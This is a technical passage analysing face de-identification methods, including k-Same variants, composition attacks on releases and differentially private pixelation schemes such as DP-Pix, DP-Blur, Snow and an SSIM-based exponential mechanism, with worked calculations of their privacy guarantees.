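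Averaging faces can also remove the information that made the pictures worth sharing. *Integrating Utility into Face De-Identification*, by Gross, Airoldi and colleagues, shows an example in which a neutral face acquires a smile at k = 5. Their *k-Same-Select* algorithm divides the faces by an attribute such as sex or expression, then runs k-Same within each subset. They tested it on 833 people from the FERET dataset, using different photographs for the gallery and the probes, and the recognition rates of both Eigenfaces and a leading commercial recogniser stayed below 1/k. Software classified sex and expression more accurately on the k-Same-Select faces than on blurred, pixelated or ordinary k-Same faces.

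The pseudocode in that paper wrongly lets the last group shrink to whatever number of faces is left. With seven faces and k = 3, the algorithm would average the seventh face with itself and publish it unchanged. The original last-group rule prevents this, but Croft and colleagues point out a related problem with dividing the faces by attribute. If a part contains fewer than k people, the holder has to merge it with another and loses the attribute.

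*k-Same-Net* (Meden, Emeršič and colleagues, 2018) uses a neural network to generate artificial faces instead of averaging the originals. The network was trained on photographs of 57 other people, called the proxy set. Its input has one switch for each of these people, and turning on k switches produces a blend of k of them. The holder still groups the original faces, but gives each group one of these artificial faces. A separate input sets the expression, so the holder can copy it from each original. On another dataset, software recognised the right expression on 81.2% of the artificial faces at k = 2 and 92.4% at k = 5.

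In tests with 50 people at a time, six recognisers identified about 2% of the k-Same-Net faces for every value of k, which is no better than guessing. The theorem guarantees only that the rate is at most 50% at k = 2. The rate was lower in the tests because the recognisers compared the artificial faces with real ones, and an artificial face contains nothing of the person it replaces. An attacker who learns which people share a face can guess among those k people without this comparison, so Meden and colleagues claim a limit of 1/k rather than 2%.

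### Is k-Same-furthest perfect?

Meng and Sun argue that earlier versions of k-Same wrongly preserve as much of a person's identity as possible, because they replace each face with the average of its closest lookalikes. Their algorithm, *k-Same-furthest*, picks a face, finds the face furthest from it, and builds a group of k faces around each, checking that the two groups don't overlap. It then replaces every face in each group with the average of the other group.

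In the six-face example, Anna, Ben and Carla would get (160, 160), and Dan, Eva and Felix would get (70, 100). A recogniser that picks the nearest original would match the first three to Dan and the other three to Ben, so it would be wrong every time. Meng and Sun prove that the recogniser is always wrong if it uses the algorithm's distance measure. They tested the method on 40 people and found a recognition rate of zero with that measure and slightly above zero with Eigenfaces. With the same measure, the rates for k-Same-M stayed 2 to 3% below 1/k.

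An attacker who knows about the swap can look for the *furthest* original instead of the nearest. For (160, 160) that is Anna, and for (70, 100) it is Eva. Each answer is right for one copy in three, so the attacker's success rate is again 1/k. If there are more than two groups, the attacker also has to work out which groups the algorithm paired. An attacker who holds the originals can do this by rerunning the algorithm, if they know the order in which it processed the faces.

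The recognition rate of zero should have been a warning. A blind guess among 40 people is right 2.5% of the time, so a recogniser that is never right does worse than guessing. Its answers therefore contain information, because the attacker can rule out the person it names.

Meng and Sun tested only recognisers that look for the best match. Their k-anonymity theorem guarantees a recognition rate of at most 1/k, and a data holder should rely on that figure rather than the test results. This matters because they recommend the method partly for giving good protection with small groups, but at k = 2 an attacker who undoes the swap is right half the time. Newton and colleagues considered a similar goal in 2003, called *wrong-map*, in which every released face has zero probability of correct recognition. They left it as an open problem.

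### Breaking the premises

The 1/k theorem has four premises:

- The set contains only one image of each person.
- The set is closed, so the holder has everyone's picture before forming the groups.
- Before seeing the face, the attacker considers every member of a group equally likely.
- The attacker uses nothing but the face.

All four can fail in ordinary use.

k-Same assumes that the set contains one image per person. If it contains three similar photographs of Anna, k-Same with k = 3 may put them in one group, and their average is still a picture of Anna. Gross and Sweeney tested this in *Towards Real-World Face De-Identification* with 203 people, each photographed with a neutral, a surprised and a squinting expression. The recognition rate was far above 1/k. When the photographs differed in lighting instead of expression, the rate exceeded 1/k at the smaller values of k.

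Their repair, called (ε, k)-map, drops the groups. (This ε is not the privacy loss of differential privacy.) It changes each picture as little as possible until k reference people are equally or almost equally likely to be the person shown, according to a statistical model of their faces. In a test with 249 people and five images of each, the recognition rate stayed below 1/k. This is weaker evidence than the original theorem. The proof above doesn't apply because the released faces are no longer identical copies, and "equally likely" holds only under the model the holder chose. The test used one simple recogniser, which picks the nearest match, and a recogniser that uses other features might still tell the faces apart.

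Gross and Sweeney contrast a closed set, such as an office building where the data holder can have a photograph of every employee, with a street corner, where nobody knows who will walk past. Photographs on social media resemble the street corner because they arrive one at a time. If a platform averaged each newcomer with two faces from a fixed gallery, an attacker who knew who was in the gallery could rule out those two and be left with the newcomer. Croft and colleagues consider collecting uploads until there are enough for a batch, but users would have to wait, and an attacker could compare each released batch with the others.

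*Equal probabilities.* Say an obfuscated face stands for five people, and the background shows a square in Lisbon. If the attacker knows that three of the five were abroad that day, two are left, and the chance of a correct guess rises from 1/5 to 1/2. More generally, suppose the attacker's probabilities for the k members were p₁ to p_k before seeing the face. All k members have the same released face, so seeing it doesn't favour any of them, and by Bayes' rule the probability of member i becomes

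pᵢ / (p₁ + … + p_k).

If one of the five lives on the square and is ten times as likely to be there as each of the others, an attacker who names that person will be right with a probability of 10/14, or 71%. The formula doesn't include the quality of the recogniser, so the attacker gains from knowing more about people's lives but not from using a better recogniser.

*Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), a survey of 112 methods, concludes that k-anonymity offers no protection against attackers with auxiliary information. I think that is too sweeping for a single release. Travel plans and home addresses help an attacker choose between the members of a group, but auxiliary images don't, even if they include the originals.

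Newton and colleagues warned that clothes, behaviour and companions could still identify a person after k-Same had replaced the face. When k-Same-Net copies expressions, those can identify people too. If Anna smiled and Ben frowned, their released faces share an identity but not an expression, and an attacker who remembers the occasion can tell which is which. Meden and colleagues acknowledge that the 1/k limit holds only if nobody can infer identity from the expression.

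### What a shared face gives away

An attacker may learn something about the person in a picture without knowing which member of the group it shows. If everyone in the group is a man over seventy, the picture shows a man over seventy. The two women in Sweeney's table who both had hypertension illustrate the same problem. k-Same makes it more likely by grouping people who look alike, and k-Same-Select does so deliberately, to preserve the shared attribute. Newton and colleagues raise a related worry, that someone could identify all k members of a group and act against them together. If the picture was taken at a protest, a person may be harmed just by being one of five suspects.

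The average can also reveal a face the attacker has never seen. Suppose Ben and Carla know they are in a group with one other person and still have their original photographs. Three times the average is (210, 300). Subtracting Ben's (72, 108) and Carla's (78, 92) leaves (60, 100), which is Anna's face. Rounding the average to whole grey levels would change each recovered value by at most 1.5. The theorem still holds, because Ben and Carla can't tell which of the three identical copies replaced Anna's picture, but they now have her photograph. The same subtraction revealed Rick's salary in the background section. Subtraction doesn't work on k-Same-Net, whose faces contain no pixels from the originals.

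A release can satisfy k-anonymity and still leave all k people recognisable. For example, a data holder could shrink the k original faces, arrange them in a collage and publish k copies of it. The release would meet the definition because nobody could tell which copy belonged to whom, but every copy would show all k faces.

Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, shows that tables can leak hidden values even if the holder treats every column as a quasi-identifier. Treating columns this way removes the need to guess which ones an attacker can look up, and k-Same does something similar for faces by averaging every pixel. The leak occurs because many methods for tables hide only as much as k-anonymity requires. Suppose a table with k = 2 lists two people as old and has a star in place of whether each is rich. If both were rich, or neither, their rows would already have matched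 and the holder would have had no reason to hide the value. So exactly one of them is rich. Cohen calls this attack *downcoding* and proves that it can recover a large share of the hidden values without outside knowledge.

The proof covers methods that replace values with broader categories, such as a city with its country, so it does not cover averages of faces. Cohen's practical attack is more relevant because it involved real data whose holders had tried carefully to protect it. Harvard and MIT had published records from their online learning platform EdX after experts made them k-anonymous with k = 5 to comply with a US student privacy law. Cohen used LinkedIn to re-identify three students and showed that thousands more were potentially vulnerable. The attack was also the first demonstration that real uses of k-anonymity can fail through composition.

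### Combining two releases

Composition is easier to exploit with photographs than with tables. Suppose someone uploads the same holiday photograph to two platforms, and each replaces the face using k-Same with k = 3. The background shows that both pictures come from the same original. On one platform, the new face is an average of Anna, Ben and Carla, and on the other it is an average of Anna, Dan and Eva. Only Anna is in both groups, so an attacker can be certain that the picture shows her, even though each release satisfies k-anonymity.

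Larger groups add only limited protection. If two platforms each put Anna in a random group of ten from the same 1,000 people, the chance that she is the only person in both groups is about 92%. Groups of lookalikes overlap more than random ones do, which gives some protection. But Croft and colleagues note that pose, angle and lighting also affect which faces count as similar. Several pictures of Anna from one afternoon could therefore end up in different groups even on the same platform.

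In *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008) studied *intersection attacks* on tables, such as the one that revealed Marcia's credit score. These attacks work because the tables list the sensitive values exactly and the attacker can tell which group a person belongs to.

Ganta and colleagues call the second property *locatability*. It is not guaranteed when a table contains averages, but they could often find a person's group by choosing the one with the closest average. This worked for about 70% of people in census data that had been grouped by similarity and then averaged. Newton and colleagues describe k-Same as the same grouping problem applied to faces, so the warning could apply to photographs too, though the success rate may differ. Ganta and colleagues don't call their result a flaw in k-anonymity, since its designers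 never intended it for independent releases. That is a reasonable defence of the designers, but it doesn't excuse a data holder who uses the method where other releases exist.

Croft and colleagues tested the attack on faces. They combined two datasets, giving 135 people, cropped the images to the faces, and adjusted the colours and contrast so that a recogniser couldn't easily tell which dataset a face came from. To imitate two uncoordinated platforms, they chose 50 people at random to appear on both and divided the other 85 evenly between them, keeping the proportion of men and women the same. They trained a separate face-generating network for each platform, then used both networks to obfuscate the faces of the 50 shared people.

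The attacker had two obfuscated pictures of each person and a neural network trained to recognise all 135 people. The network gave every person a score for each picture, and the attacker added each person's two scores. For k-Same, the attacker also knew who was in each group, kept only the people who were in both groups, and chose the one with the highest total. The re-identification rate rose far above 1/k.

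Croft and colleagues say this was a worst case, because the attacker was given the exact groups. A real attacker would have to estimate them, perhaps by taking the recogniser's k best matches for each picture, and would make some mistakes. The guarantee still failed, because it was supposed to hold even in the worst case.

Croft and colleagues ran the same test on their own differentially private method, which adds random noise to the numbers from which the network draws a face. This method has no groups to intersect, so the attacker chose the person with the highest total score. They averaged the results over ten pairs of pictures for each person. A second picture helped the attacker too, but less than with k-Same, and the difference became marginal when ε was below about 300.

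In this method, the permitted privacy loss is ε multiplied by the distance between two faces, where the greatest possible distance is 1. For two faces 0.01 apart, an ε of 300, which would be meaningless on the scale used so far, lets one picture shift the attacker's odds by a factor of up to e³, or about 20. Two pictures can shift them by up to e⁶, or about 400. The second picture therefore made the guarantee much weaker, even though the measured success hardly changed. Adding scores is a simple attack, and one designed for pairs of noisy pictures might do better. The experiment does establish that a second release raises the limit on privacy loss by a known amount under differential privacy, whereas it leaves no limit under k-Same.

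### Coordinated releases and narrower claims

One defence is to keep the groups fixed across releases, much as Sweeney proposed basing each new release of a table on the earlier ones. If Anna always shares a face with Ben and Carla, an attacker who compares two releases learns nothing new about who is in her group. But the holder then has to recognise Anna in every new picture, even when she is a stranger in the background. Croft and colleagues doubt that software can do this without mistakes or manual labelling. The holder would also need to keep a searchable record of everyone's real face, which is itself a privacy risk. Two companies could coordinate their groups only by telling each other whose pictures they have.

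The other reply is to make a narrower claim. Newton and colleagues limited their guarantee to the face from the start, and it can be stated so that it holds whatever else the attacker knows: seeing the released face doesn't change the attacker's odds between any two members of the same group. If the clothes made Anna twice as likely as Ben beforehand, she is still twice as likely afterwards. Croft and colleagues consider the limit to the face a major restriction, because most photographs contain many other clues. That is true of street scenes and holiday pictures, but for a single release of cropped faces, say for research on expressions, the narrower claim may be all the holder needs.

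k-anonymity hides a person only among the others in the same group. In a release of 805 faces with k = 10, an attacker can use a shared face to rule out 795 people. Differential privacy prevents this at any finite ε if all faces count as neighbours, because any output that is possible for one person must be possible for every other. A differentially private method based on random noise can also obfuscate a single photograph on its own, whereas k-Same needs photographs of at least k − 1 other people to average with it.

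## Differential privacy for pixels

Liyue Fan proposed the first definition of neighbouring inputs for single images in *Image Pixelization with Differential Privacy* (2018). Two images are neighbours if they have the same size and differ in at most m pixels. Each pixel corresponds to a row in a table, and m is the maximum number of rows that may differ.

The holder is meant to choose m to match the size of whatever needs hiding. Fan (2019), in *Differential Privacy for Image Publication*, puts the area around the eyes at about 120 pixels in one set of small face pictures, and a pedestrian in a surveillance image at about 360. If the object covers no more than m pixels, the picture with it and the same picture without it are neighbours.

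### DP-Pix and DP-Blur

The most direct method would add Laplace noise to every pixel. Each of the m pixels can change by up to 255 grey levels, so the sensitivity is 255m. With m = 16 and ε = 0.5, the noise would have a scale of 8,160 on values that run from 0 to 255. Fan's method, *DP-Pix*, reduces this by pixelating first:

1. Divide the image into blocks of b × b pixels.
2. Calculate the average of each block.
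3. Add independent Laplace noise with scale 255m/(b²ε) to each average.
4. Set negative results to 0 and results above 255 to 255.
5. Give every pixel in a block the block's noisy value.

The noise scale depends on the sensitivity of the averages. A block's average is the sum of its b² pixel values divided by b², so changing one pixel by 255 changes the average by 255/b². Changing m pixels, whether in one block or several, changes the averages by a total of at most 255m/b². The Laplace mechanism's noise scale is this sensitivity divided by ε. Steps 4 and 5 are post-processing, so the complete method is ε-differentially private for neighbours that differ in m pixels.

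In this proof, pixelation only reduces the noise required, and ε is the same for every block size. Larger blocks lose more detail but need less noise, so some intermediate size gives the most accurate picture. On iris photographs, Reilly and Fan found the smallest error at b = 4 when ε was 0.5 or 1, and at b = 10 when ε was 0.1. These figures are for grey images. A colour image needs three times as much noise because each pixel has three values that can all change.

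*DP-Blur* runs DP-Pix with small blocks, enlarges the result to the original size and applies a Gaussian blur. The blur is post-processing too, so ε stays the same. With Fan's default blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, m = 16 and ε = 0.5, the noise has a scale of 510, but the blur averages out much of it.

### A face at ε = 0.5

Fan tested both methods on the AT&T faces, 400 grey photographs of 40 people. Each photograph measures 92 × 112 pixels, or 10,304 pixels, and blocks of 16 × 16 reduce it to 42 values. With m = 16 and ε = 0.5, the noise scale is 255 · 16/(256 · 0.5), or about 32 grey levels. The noise changes a block's value by less than 22 levels half of the time.

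Fan ran a parrot attack with a neural network on these faces, then repeated it on the MNIST digits. The figures are the percentages that the network identified correctly:

| Method | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | Without noise | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-Pix, faces | 3.75% | 43.75% | 77.5% | 96.25% | 2.5% |
| DP-Blur, faces | 1.25% | 7.5% | 17.5% | 88.75% | 2.5% |
| DP-Pix, digits | 16.4% | 21.5% | 23.0% | 52.1% | 10% |
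| DP-Blur, digits | 11.4% | 11.8% | 13.4% | 76.4% | 10% |

With 40 candidates and ε = 0.5, the identification bound is 4.1%. The network reached 43.75%, more than ten times the bound. The proof is still correct, because the bound holds only if any two faces are neighbours. With m = 16, two pictures are neighbours only if they differ in at most 16 pixels, the area of a 4 × 4 patch.

Turning one person's photograph into another's can take 10,304/16 = 644 steps between neighbouring images, so by group privacy the privacy loss for the whole picture is up to 644 · 0.5 = 322. At that value the identification bound is 100% to more than a hundred decimal places, so the theorem does not protect the person in the picture from being named.

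The holder can choose a larger m, but the noise grows with it. For the AT&T faces, with b = 16 and a stated ε of 0.5, the figures are:

| m | Area that m pixels cover | Noise scale, in grey levels | Privacy loss for the whole picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | A 4 × 4 patch | 32 | 322 |
| 120 | The area around the eyes | 239 | 43 |
| 10,304 | The whole picture | about 20,500 | 0.5 |

At a scale of 20,500, more than 99% of the blocks would come out completely black or completely white, and which of the two would be almost random. Larger blocks don't solve the problem, because even if the holder reduced the entire face to a single average, hiding it at ε = 0.5 would take noise with a scale of 255/0.5 = 510, twice the full range of grey levels. This is the difficulty of the local model again, since there are no other records to average with.

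Haffar, Sánchez and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in *Explainability-Driven Incremental Image Anonymization*. They argue that differential privacy is meant to cover all the data about a person, and 16 pixels out of more than 10,000 are only 0.16% of a face. They also say that enough noise to cover the whole image would leave it nearly random. Li and Clifton (2021) describe the guarantee as pixel-wise in *Differentially Private Imaging via Latent Space Manipulation*, and still find the pictures far from satisfactory.

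A narrow choice of neighbours is legitimate. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a PhD thesis on differential privacy, points out that the definition is easy to adapt to protect, for instance, a single sensitive field or a whole group of people. DP-Pix with m = 16 protects details such as a small scar or one letter on a distant sign, but only as far as the rest of the picture doesn't reveal them, and adjacent pixels are usually similar. A guarantee for 16 pixels can't be expected to hide who a portrait shows, because cutting those pixels out wouldn't hide it either.

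Fan's own examples imply much larger values. If the holder wants to hide the eyes, m should be about 120. Croft and colleagues read the definition this way and would set m to 10,000 for a face of 100 × 100 pixels.

### The 3.75% at ε = 0.1

Fan concludes that the noise greatly reduces re-identification. The table supports this for the network Fan used, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it for other attackers. At ε = 0.1 the loss for the whole picture is still 64, so the bound is again practically 100%. A better attack could therefore raise the measured 3.75%.

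The measurement also uses few pictures. All the rates for faces are multiples of 1.25%, which fits a test set of 80 photographs, two per person, the split Reilly and Fan describe for the same dataset. If the test set was that size, the network named three faces correctly, while guessing would get two right on average. Fan remarks that DP-Blur at ε = 0.1 makes the attack harder than random guessing, but a rate of 1.25% would mean one correct answer instead of two. On the blurred digits, the network learnt to answer "1" every time because that is the most common digit in the set.

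An example shows why the rates fall so steeply. Suppose the attacker has the original photographs of two people, and their block averages differ by 20 grey levels in each of the 42 blocks. At ε = 0.5 the noise scale is about 32, so the largest possible privacy loss between the two pictures is 42 · 20/32, or about 26. The typical loss is smaller, because the noisy values rarely point to the right person in every block. For Laplace noise with scale s, a difference of d levels adds an average of d/s + e^(−d/s) − 1 to the loss. The total over the 42 blocks is about 6.8, so a typical output makes the right person nearly 900 times as likely as the wrong one. At ε = 0.1 the noise scale is 159 and the total is 0.3, so the right person is only 1.4 times as likely.

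The low rate at ε = 0.1 is therefore probably not due only to a weak network. For two faces as similar as these, most of the information is gone. But this depends on how much the faces differ, which is not part of the proof, and on the attacker having only one picture. Ten noisy pictures made from the same original would raise the total tenfold, to about 3.2, and the factor to about 24.

An attacker willing to put in more effort could also train on many noisy copies of each auxiliary image. However, an attacker usually has different photographs of the person rather than the original, and changes in pose and lighting make matching harder.

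### Publishing some of the true pixels

Reilly and Fan compared DP-Pix with two methods that add no noise to the pixels they publish. *DP-Samp*, which they adapted from a method for video, releases a small sample of true pixels and fills in the rest. It first groups the pixels into clusters by grey value and takes the most common value in each cluster. It then divides ε among these values, giving more to the values that occur more often. If a value occurs c times and its share of the privacy loss is εᵢ, the method publishes x randomly chosen pixels with that value, in their true positions. The number x is the largest for which

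C(c, x) / C(c − m, x) ≤ e^(εᵢ),

where C(c, x) is the number of ways to choose x pixels out of c. Interpolation between the published pixels supplies all the others.

For m = 1 the left side equals c/(c − x), so x can be at most c(1 − e^(−εᵢ)). Suppose there are 48 grey values with 200 pixels each, and ε = 0.5. Dividing ε equally gives each value an εᵢ of about 0.0104, which allows two of its pixels to be published. The holder publishes 96 true pixels out of 10,304 and interpolates the remaining 99%.

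The clustering step uses the original image and adds no randomness, so neighbouring images can produce different lists of grey values. Reilly and Fan acknowledge that this step is not private and suggest replacing it with a differentially private clustering method. Without that replacement, the complete method has no valid ε.

The sampling step is not ε-differentially private, at least for the published sample, although they consider it to be. Suppose a pixel has the value 90 in one image and 200 in its neighbour. The first image can produce a sample that shows 90 at that position, with a probability of 2/200 in the example above, but the second cannot. No finite ε allows an output that is possible for one neighbour and impossible for the other, which is also why fixed blurring fails. The inequality for x covers only the samples that miss the changed pixel. To cover the others, the guarantee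 would need a δ of at least 1%.

*Snow*, a method designed for eye-tracking pictures, is simpler, and its guarantee explicitly depends on δ. It sets a randomly chosen share 1 − δ of the pixels to middle grey (127) and leaves the rest unchanged. This satisfies (0, δ)-differential privacy for images that differ in one pixel. Suppose the method greys out the same random positions in both images. With probability 1 − δ, these positions include the changed pixel and the outputs are identical, so the probability of any set of outputs differs by at most δ between the two images.

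This is a larger version of the mechanism that prints one random record in full. A δ of 1/10,304 would leave about one true pixel of an AT&T face, and a δ of 0.5 leaves 5,152. The guarantee weakens quickly when more than one pixel differs. At δ = 0.5, two images that differ in ten pixels produce the same output only if all ten turn grey, which has a probability of about one in a thousand. For two different faces, the effective δ is practically 1. *Differentially Private Obfuscation for Face and Eye Images* observes that any δ large enough to make Snow's pictures useful counts as poor privacy by common standards.

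Reilly and Fan trained a separate network for every method and setting, again on the 40 AT&T people. The rates of correct identification were:

| Privacy loss ε | DP-Pix, 4 × 4 blocks | DP-Samp |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 9% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 35% |
| 1 | 68% | 51% |
| 5 | 83% | 77% |
| 10 | 81% | 83% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, since DP-Samp doesn't satisfy the definition at the stated ε. Reilly and Fan also don't say which m they used in the attacks. They report only m = 1, for a sample picture made with DP-Samp. If the attacks also used m = 1, the DP-Pix noise at ε = 0.5 had a scale of 255/(16 · 0.5), or about 32 grey levels. Fan's test had the same noise scale but 42 large blocks instead of 644 small ones, which would explain why the network was right 68% of the time here and only 43.75% there. With m = 16, the scale would have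 been 510, and a rate of 68% would be surprising.

At m = 1, a stated ε of 0.5 covers only one pixel, and the privacy loss for the whole image is 5,152. Reilly and Fan recommend DP-Pix with ε of at most 0.1 where practical protection matters most, but in their table the re-identification rate at ε = 0.1 is 10%, four times the rate for guessing.

### Why filtering Snow raised the number of matches

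Reilly and Fan tested Snow on the same faces and on CASIA, a set of 2,400 iris photographs of 60 people. For the irises they used standard recognition software, which turns each iris into a string of bits and accepts a match if fewer than 35% of the bits differ from a stored string. They repeated both tests after applying a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of the 3 × 3 pixels around it.

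| Share of pixels untouched (δ) | Faces, Snow | Faces, after filter | Irises, Snow | Irises, after filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.33 | 13% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 86% | 54% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 85% | 81% | 5% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 91% | 91% | 10% | 77% |

At δ = 0.8, the filter raised iris matches from 10% to 77%. The filter uses only the obfuscated image, so by the post-processing property the guarantee remains (0, 0.8). A particular program can still do better on the filtered image. The iris software is designed for clean photographs, and the grey dots interfere with it. When only a fifth of the pixels are grey, the median of nine values is usually close to the true one, so the filter removes the dots and the software works again.

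As with restored faces, the filter added no information about the original. An attacker can apply it without help, as Reilly and Fan point out, so the 10% was an underestimate of the risk.

The face results are the opposite because a network trained on Snow pictures had already learnt to ignore the dots. At δ = 0.5, about half of any nine pixels are grey, so the middle value is usually 127 and the filter removes most of the face. Re-identification fell from 75% to 9%. If the holder publishes only the filtered picture, nobody else can recover the removed detail from it.

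In the iris test, DP-Pix allowed no matches at any ε from 0.01 to 10, and Reilly and Fan call it resistant to such attacks. But the software had never seen a pixelated iris, so this was a test of naive recognition, the same kind of test in which a bar over the eyes seemed to work. The test is realistic for a thief who wants to unlock a device with a stolen picture and can't retrain the software on it, but it doesn't establish that an attacker with a specially trained network would fail.

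Snow kept more of the information eye-tracking researchers need than DP-Pix did. At δ = 0.5, software found the pupil with high confidence in 80% of the pictures, and its estimate of where the eye was looking shifted by 1.8 degrees on average. With DP-Pix, it found the pupil with high confidence in fewer than 50% of the pictures at every ε, because pixelation removes detail even with almost no noise.

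### Different block sizes within one image

Fan's method treats a face and the wall behind it alike. *A Parallel Region-Adaptive Differential Privacy Framework for Image Pixelization* (Liu, November 2025) uses large blocks for the background and smaller ones for people. A mask, usually from software that cuts out human figures, marks where the people are. The method adds Laplace noise to each region according to its block size, with scale 255m/(b²ε) for the background and 255m/(s²ε) for people, where s is the width of the smaller blocks.

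The proof uses *parallel composition*, the rule that applying ε-differentially private mechanisms to separate parts of the data keeps the total privacy loss at most ε. Here, if m₁ of the changed pixels lie in the background and m₂ in a person, the losses are at most εm₁/m and εm₂/m, which sum to at most ε because m₁ + m₂ is at most m.

This is correct for a fixed mask, but the software calculates the mask from the image, and Liu's storage format saves it without noise. Two neighbouring images can have different masks and therefore different block layouts in their outputs. An observer who sees the layout can then rule out one of the two images, so the complete method has no finite ε. A holder could fix this by choosing the layout independently of the image, but the layout would then no longer adapt to the image.

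Liu's results suggest that the mask reveals a good deal. With ε = 0.5, m = 32, background blocks of 32 × 32 and person blocks of 4 × 4, the outlines that software drew around the figures in a set of obfuscated portraits overlapped the true ones by 0.949 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.957 for the original photographs. Liu takes this as evidence that the method preserves useful structure. But at these settings the noise scale is 1,020 inside the figure and 16 outside it, so the figure is a patch of mostly black and white blocks on a smooth background, and the software is probably finding the outline of the mask. When Liu used large blocks everywhere, which put much less noise on the person, the overlap fell to nearly zero.

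Edges cause a smaller problem. If the picture's width is not a multiple of the block size, Liu's fast version fills the last blocks with mirrored pixels. A pixel near the edge can then count twice, or four times in a corner, and the noise isn't scaled up to match. The original method, as Liu describes it, leaves those blocks incomplete. The AT&T faces are 92 pixels wide, so their last column of blocks is only 12 pixels across, and each pixel in it counts for 1/192 of an average instead of 1/256. A stated ε of 0.5 is actually 0.67 in those blocks, and the loss for the whole picture is 336 instead of 322. Choosing a block size that divides the width and height avoids both problems.

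To test re-identification, Liu took two photographs each of 100 celebrities, obfuscated one of each pair and used ArcFace, a widely used face recogniser, to match it against the clear photographs. ArcFace identified 89% of the faces correctly without obfuscation, 48% at ε = 10 and 1% at ε = 0.1, the rate expected from guessing. Liu set m to 1 because a larger m would have pushed all the rates close to 1% and hidden the effect of the other settings. The guarantee therefore covered one pixel. The test again measured naive recognition, because ArcFace had not been trained on obfuscated faces.

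### The noise in Meta's study

Besides plain pixelation, Mahloujifar and colleagues tested a version of DP-Pix with Gaussian noise. They divided the private region into 4 × 4 blocks and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.04 to each. Their pixel values seem to range from 0 to 1, because they represent a black image by zeros and its opposite by ones. On that range, 0.04 is equivalent to about ten of 256 grey levels, whereas on a range from 0 to 255 it would be negligible.

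They don't convert this into an ε, but one can be calculated under the strict definition, in which any two faces are neighbours. Each of the sixteen averages can change by at most 1, so the straight-line sensitivity for a grey image is √16 = 4, a hundred times the standard deviation of the noise. For forty people, the identification bound for Gaussian noise is indistinguishable from 100%. With δ set to one in 100,000, ε is about 5,400, and it is larger for colour images. Lowering the bound to 17% would require a standard deviation of 4, or 1,020 grey levels.

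These figures are worst cases, for a black face against a white one. But if two people's averages differ by 0.1, or 25 grey levels, in every block, the distance between their pixelated pictures is √16 · 0.1 = 0.4, ten times the standard deviation. An attacker who has both originals and picks the nearer one would be right more than 99.9999% of the time.

A trained classifier correctly identified 80.9% of the MNIST digits with the noise and 83.5% without it. For the house numbers, the figures were 49.2% and 55.1%. Mahloujifar and colleagues suspect that the noise was too weak to matter.

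They had rejected the strict definition in advance, because making any two people's faces indistinguishable is harder than hiding who someone is. This is reasonable, since a face can be safe if it blends in with a few hundred similar ones, even if it remains distinct from all the others. Instead of an ε, they prove a limit on how far apart two people's obfuscated photographs can be, measured by the Rényi divergence, which is zero when nobody can tell the two apart. The limit is αW²/σ², where α > 1 is the order of the divergence and W measures the distance between the two people's sets of photographs. For the pair in the example, even if W counts only the differences between the sixteen averages, the limit is 100α. The limit would become useful with much more noise, or for people who look nearly the same.

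### Making any two images neighbours

Croft and colleagues designed a pixel method that does satisfy the strict definition. They use the *exponential mechanism*, which scores every possible output for quality and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(ε′q), where q is the score and ε′ is a privacy parameter, so better outputs are more likely. Their score is SSIM, a standard measure of how similar two images look to people. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows, so it penalises a slight change of contrast across the picture much less than scattered wrong pixels.

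Scoring every possible image is infeasible because even a colour picture of 10 × 10 pixels has 256^300 versions. Croft and colleagues therefore pixelate the image, allow each block only four brightness levels per colour, and choose the output in windows of 3 × 3 blocks. Each window then has 4⁹ = 262,144 candidates, which an ordinary computer can score.

Replacing the content of a window changes every score by at most 1. This changes the factor e^(ε′q) for a given output by at most e^(ε′), and the sum of all the factors, by which the mechanism divides, by at most e^(ε′) again. So each window has a privacy loss of 2ε′, however much its content changes, and the losses of all the windows add up to ε. (The proof assumes that SSIM lies between 0 and 1. The usual formula can give negative scores when light and dark are reversed, so the holder would have to raise those to 0.)

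Because the sum covers the whole image, any two pictures of the same size are neighbours and the identification bound applies in full, but each window gets only a small part of ε. Croft and colleagues tested the method on colour photographs of about 500 people, scaled to 128 × 128 pixels. With blocks of 16 × 16, their formula gives ε′ = 0.023ε. At ε = 1, a perfect patch is at most 2.4% more likely than the worst of the 262,144 candidates, so the output is almost random. At ε = 100, the perfect patch is about ten times as likely as the worst, but the other candidates still vastly outnumber it.

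Their pictures scored better on SSIM than pictures with Laplace noise at the same ε. The difference was clearest at ε below 1,000, a range they describe as strong privacy, but on the usual scale an ε of several hundred does not limit re-identification. Lightly blurring the pictures after adding the noise improved the score in every configuration without weakening the privacy guarantee.

They also ran a parrot attack with FaceNet, another face recognition network. With blocks of 16 × 16, it correctly identified fewer than 2% of the people at every ε they tried, even when ε was so large that there was hardly any noise. They attribute this to the pixelation. The small training set, with ten photographs per person, probably contributed too. McPherson and colleagues, who recognised 57.6% of their pixelated celebrities, had more than a hundred photographs per person, and 196 blocks per face instead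 of 64.

Croft and colleagues found it odd that images looked so thoroughly obfuscated at such high values of ε. They suggest that counting changed pixels may be the wrong way to define neighbouring images, and that a guarantee based on the distance between two images might describe the protection better.

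## Differential privacy for features and latent codes

A guarantee based on distance already existed for other kinds of data. In *metric privacy*, which Chatzikokolakis, Andrés and colleagues set out in *Broadening the scope of Differential Privacy using metrics*, the permitted privacy loss grows with the distance between two inputs. If d(x, x′) is that distance, on whatever measure the designer chooses, a mechanism M has to satisfy, for every pair of inputs and every set S of outputs,

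Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

Ordinary differential privacy is the special case in which the distance d is the number of people whose records differ between two datasets. DP-Pix also fits the formula if d counts the pixels that differ between two images in steps of m. Later image methods keep the formula but measure distance between features that a computer extracts from the images, or between latent codes, the lists of numbers a generative model uses to represent images.

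### Restaurants in Paris

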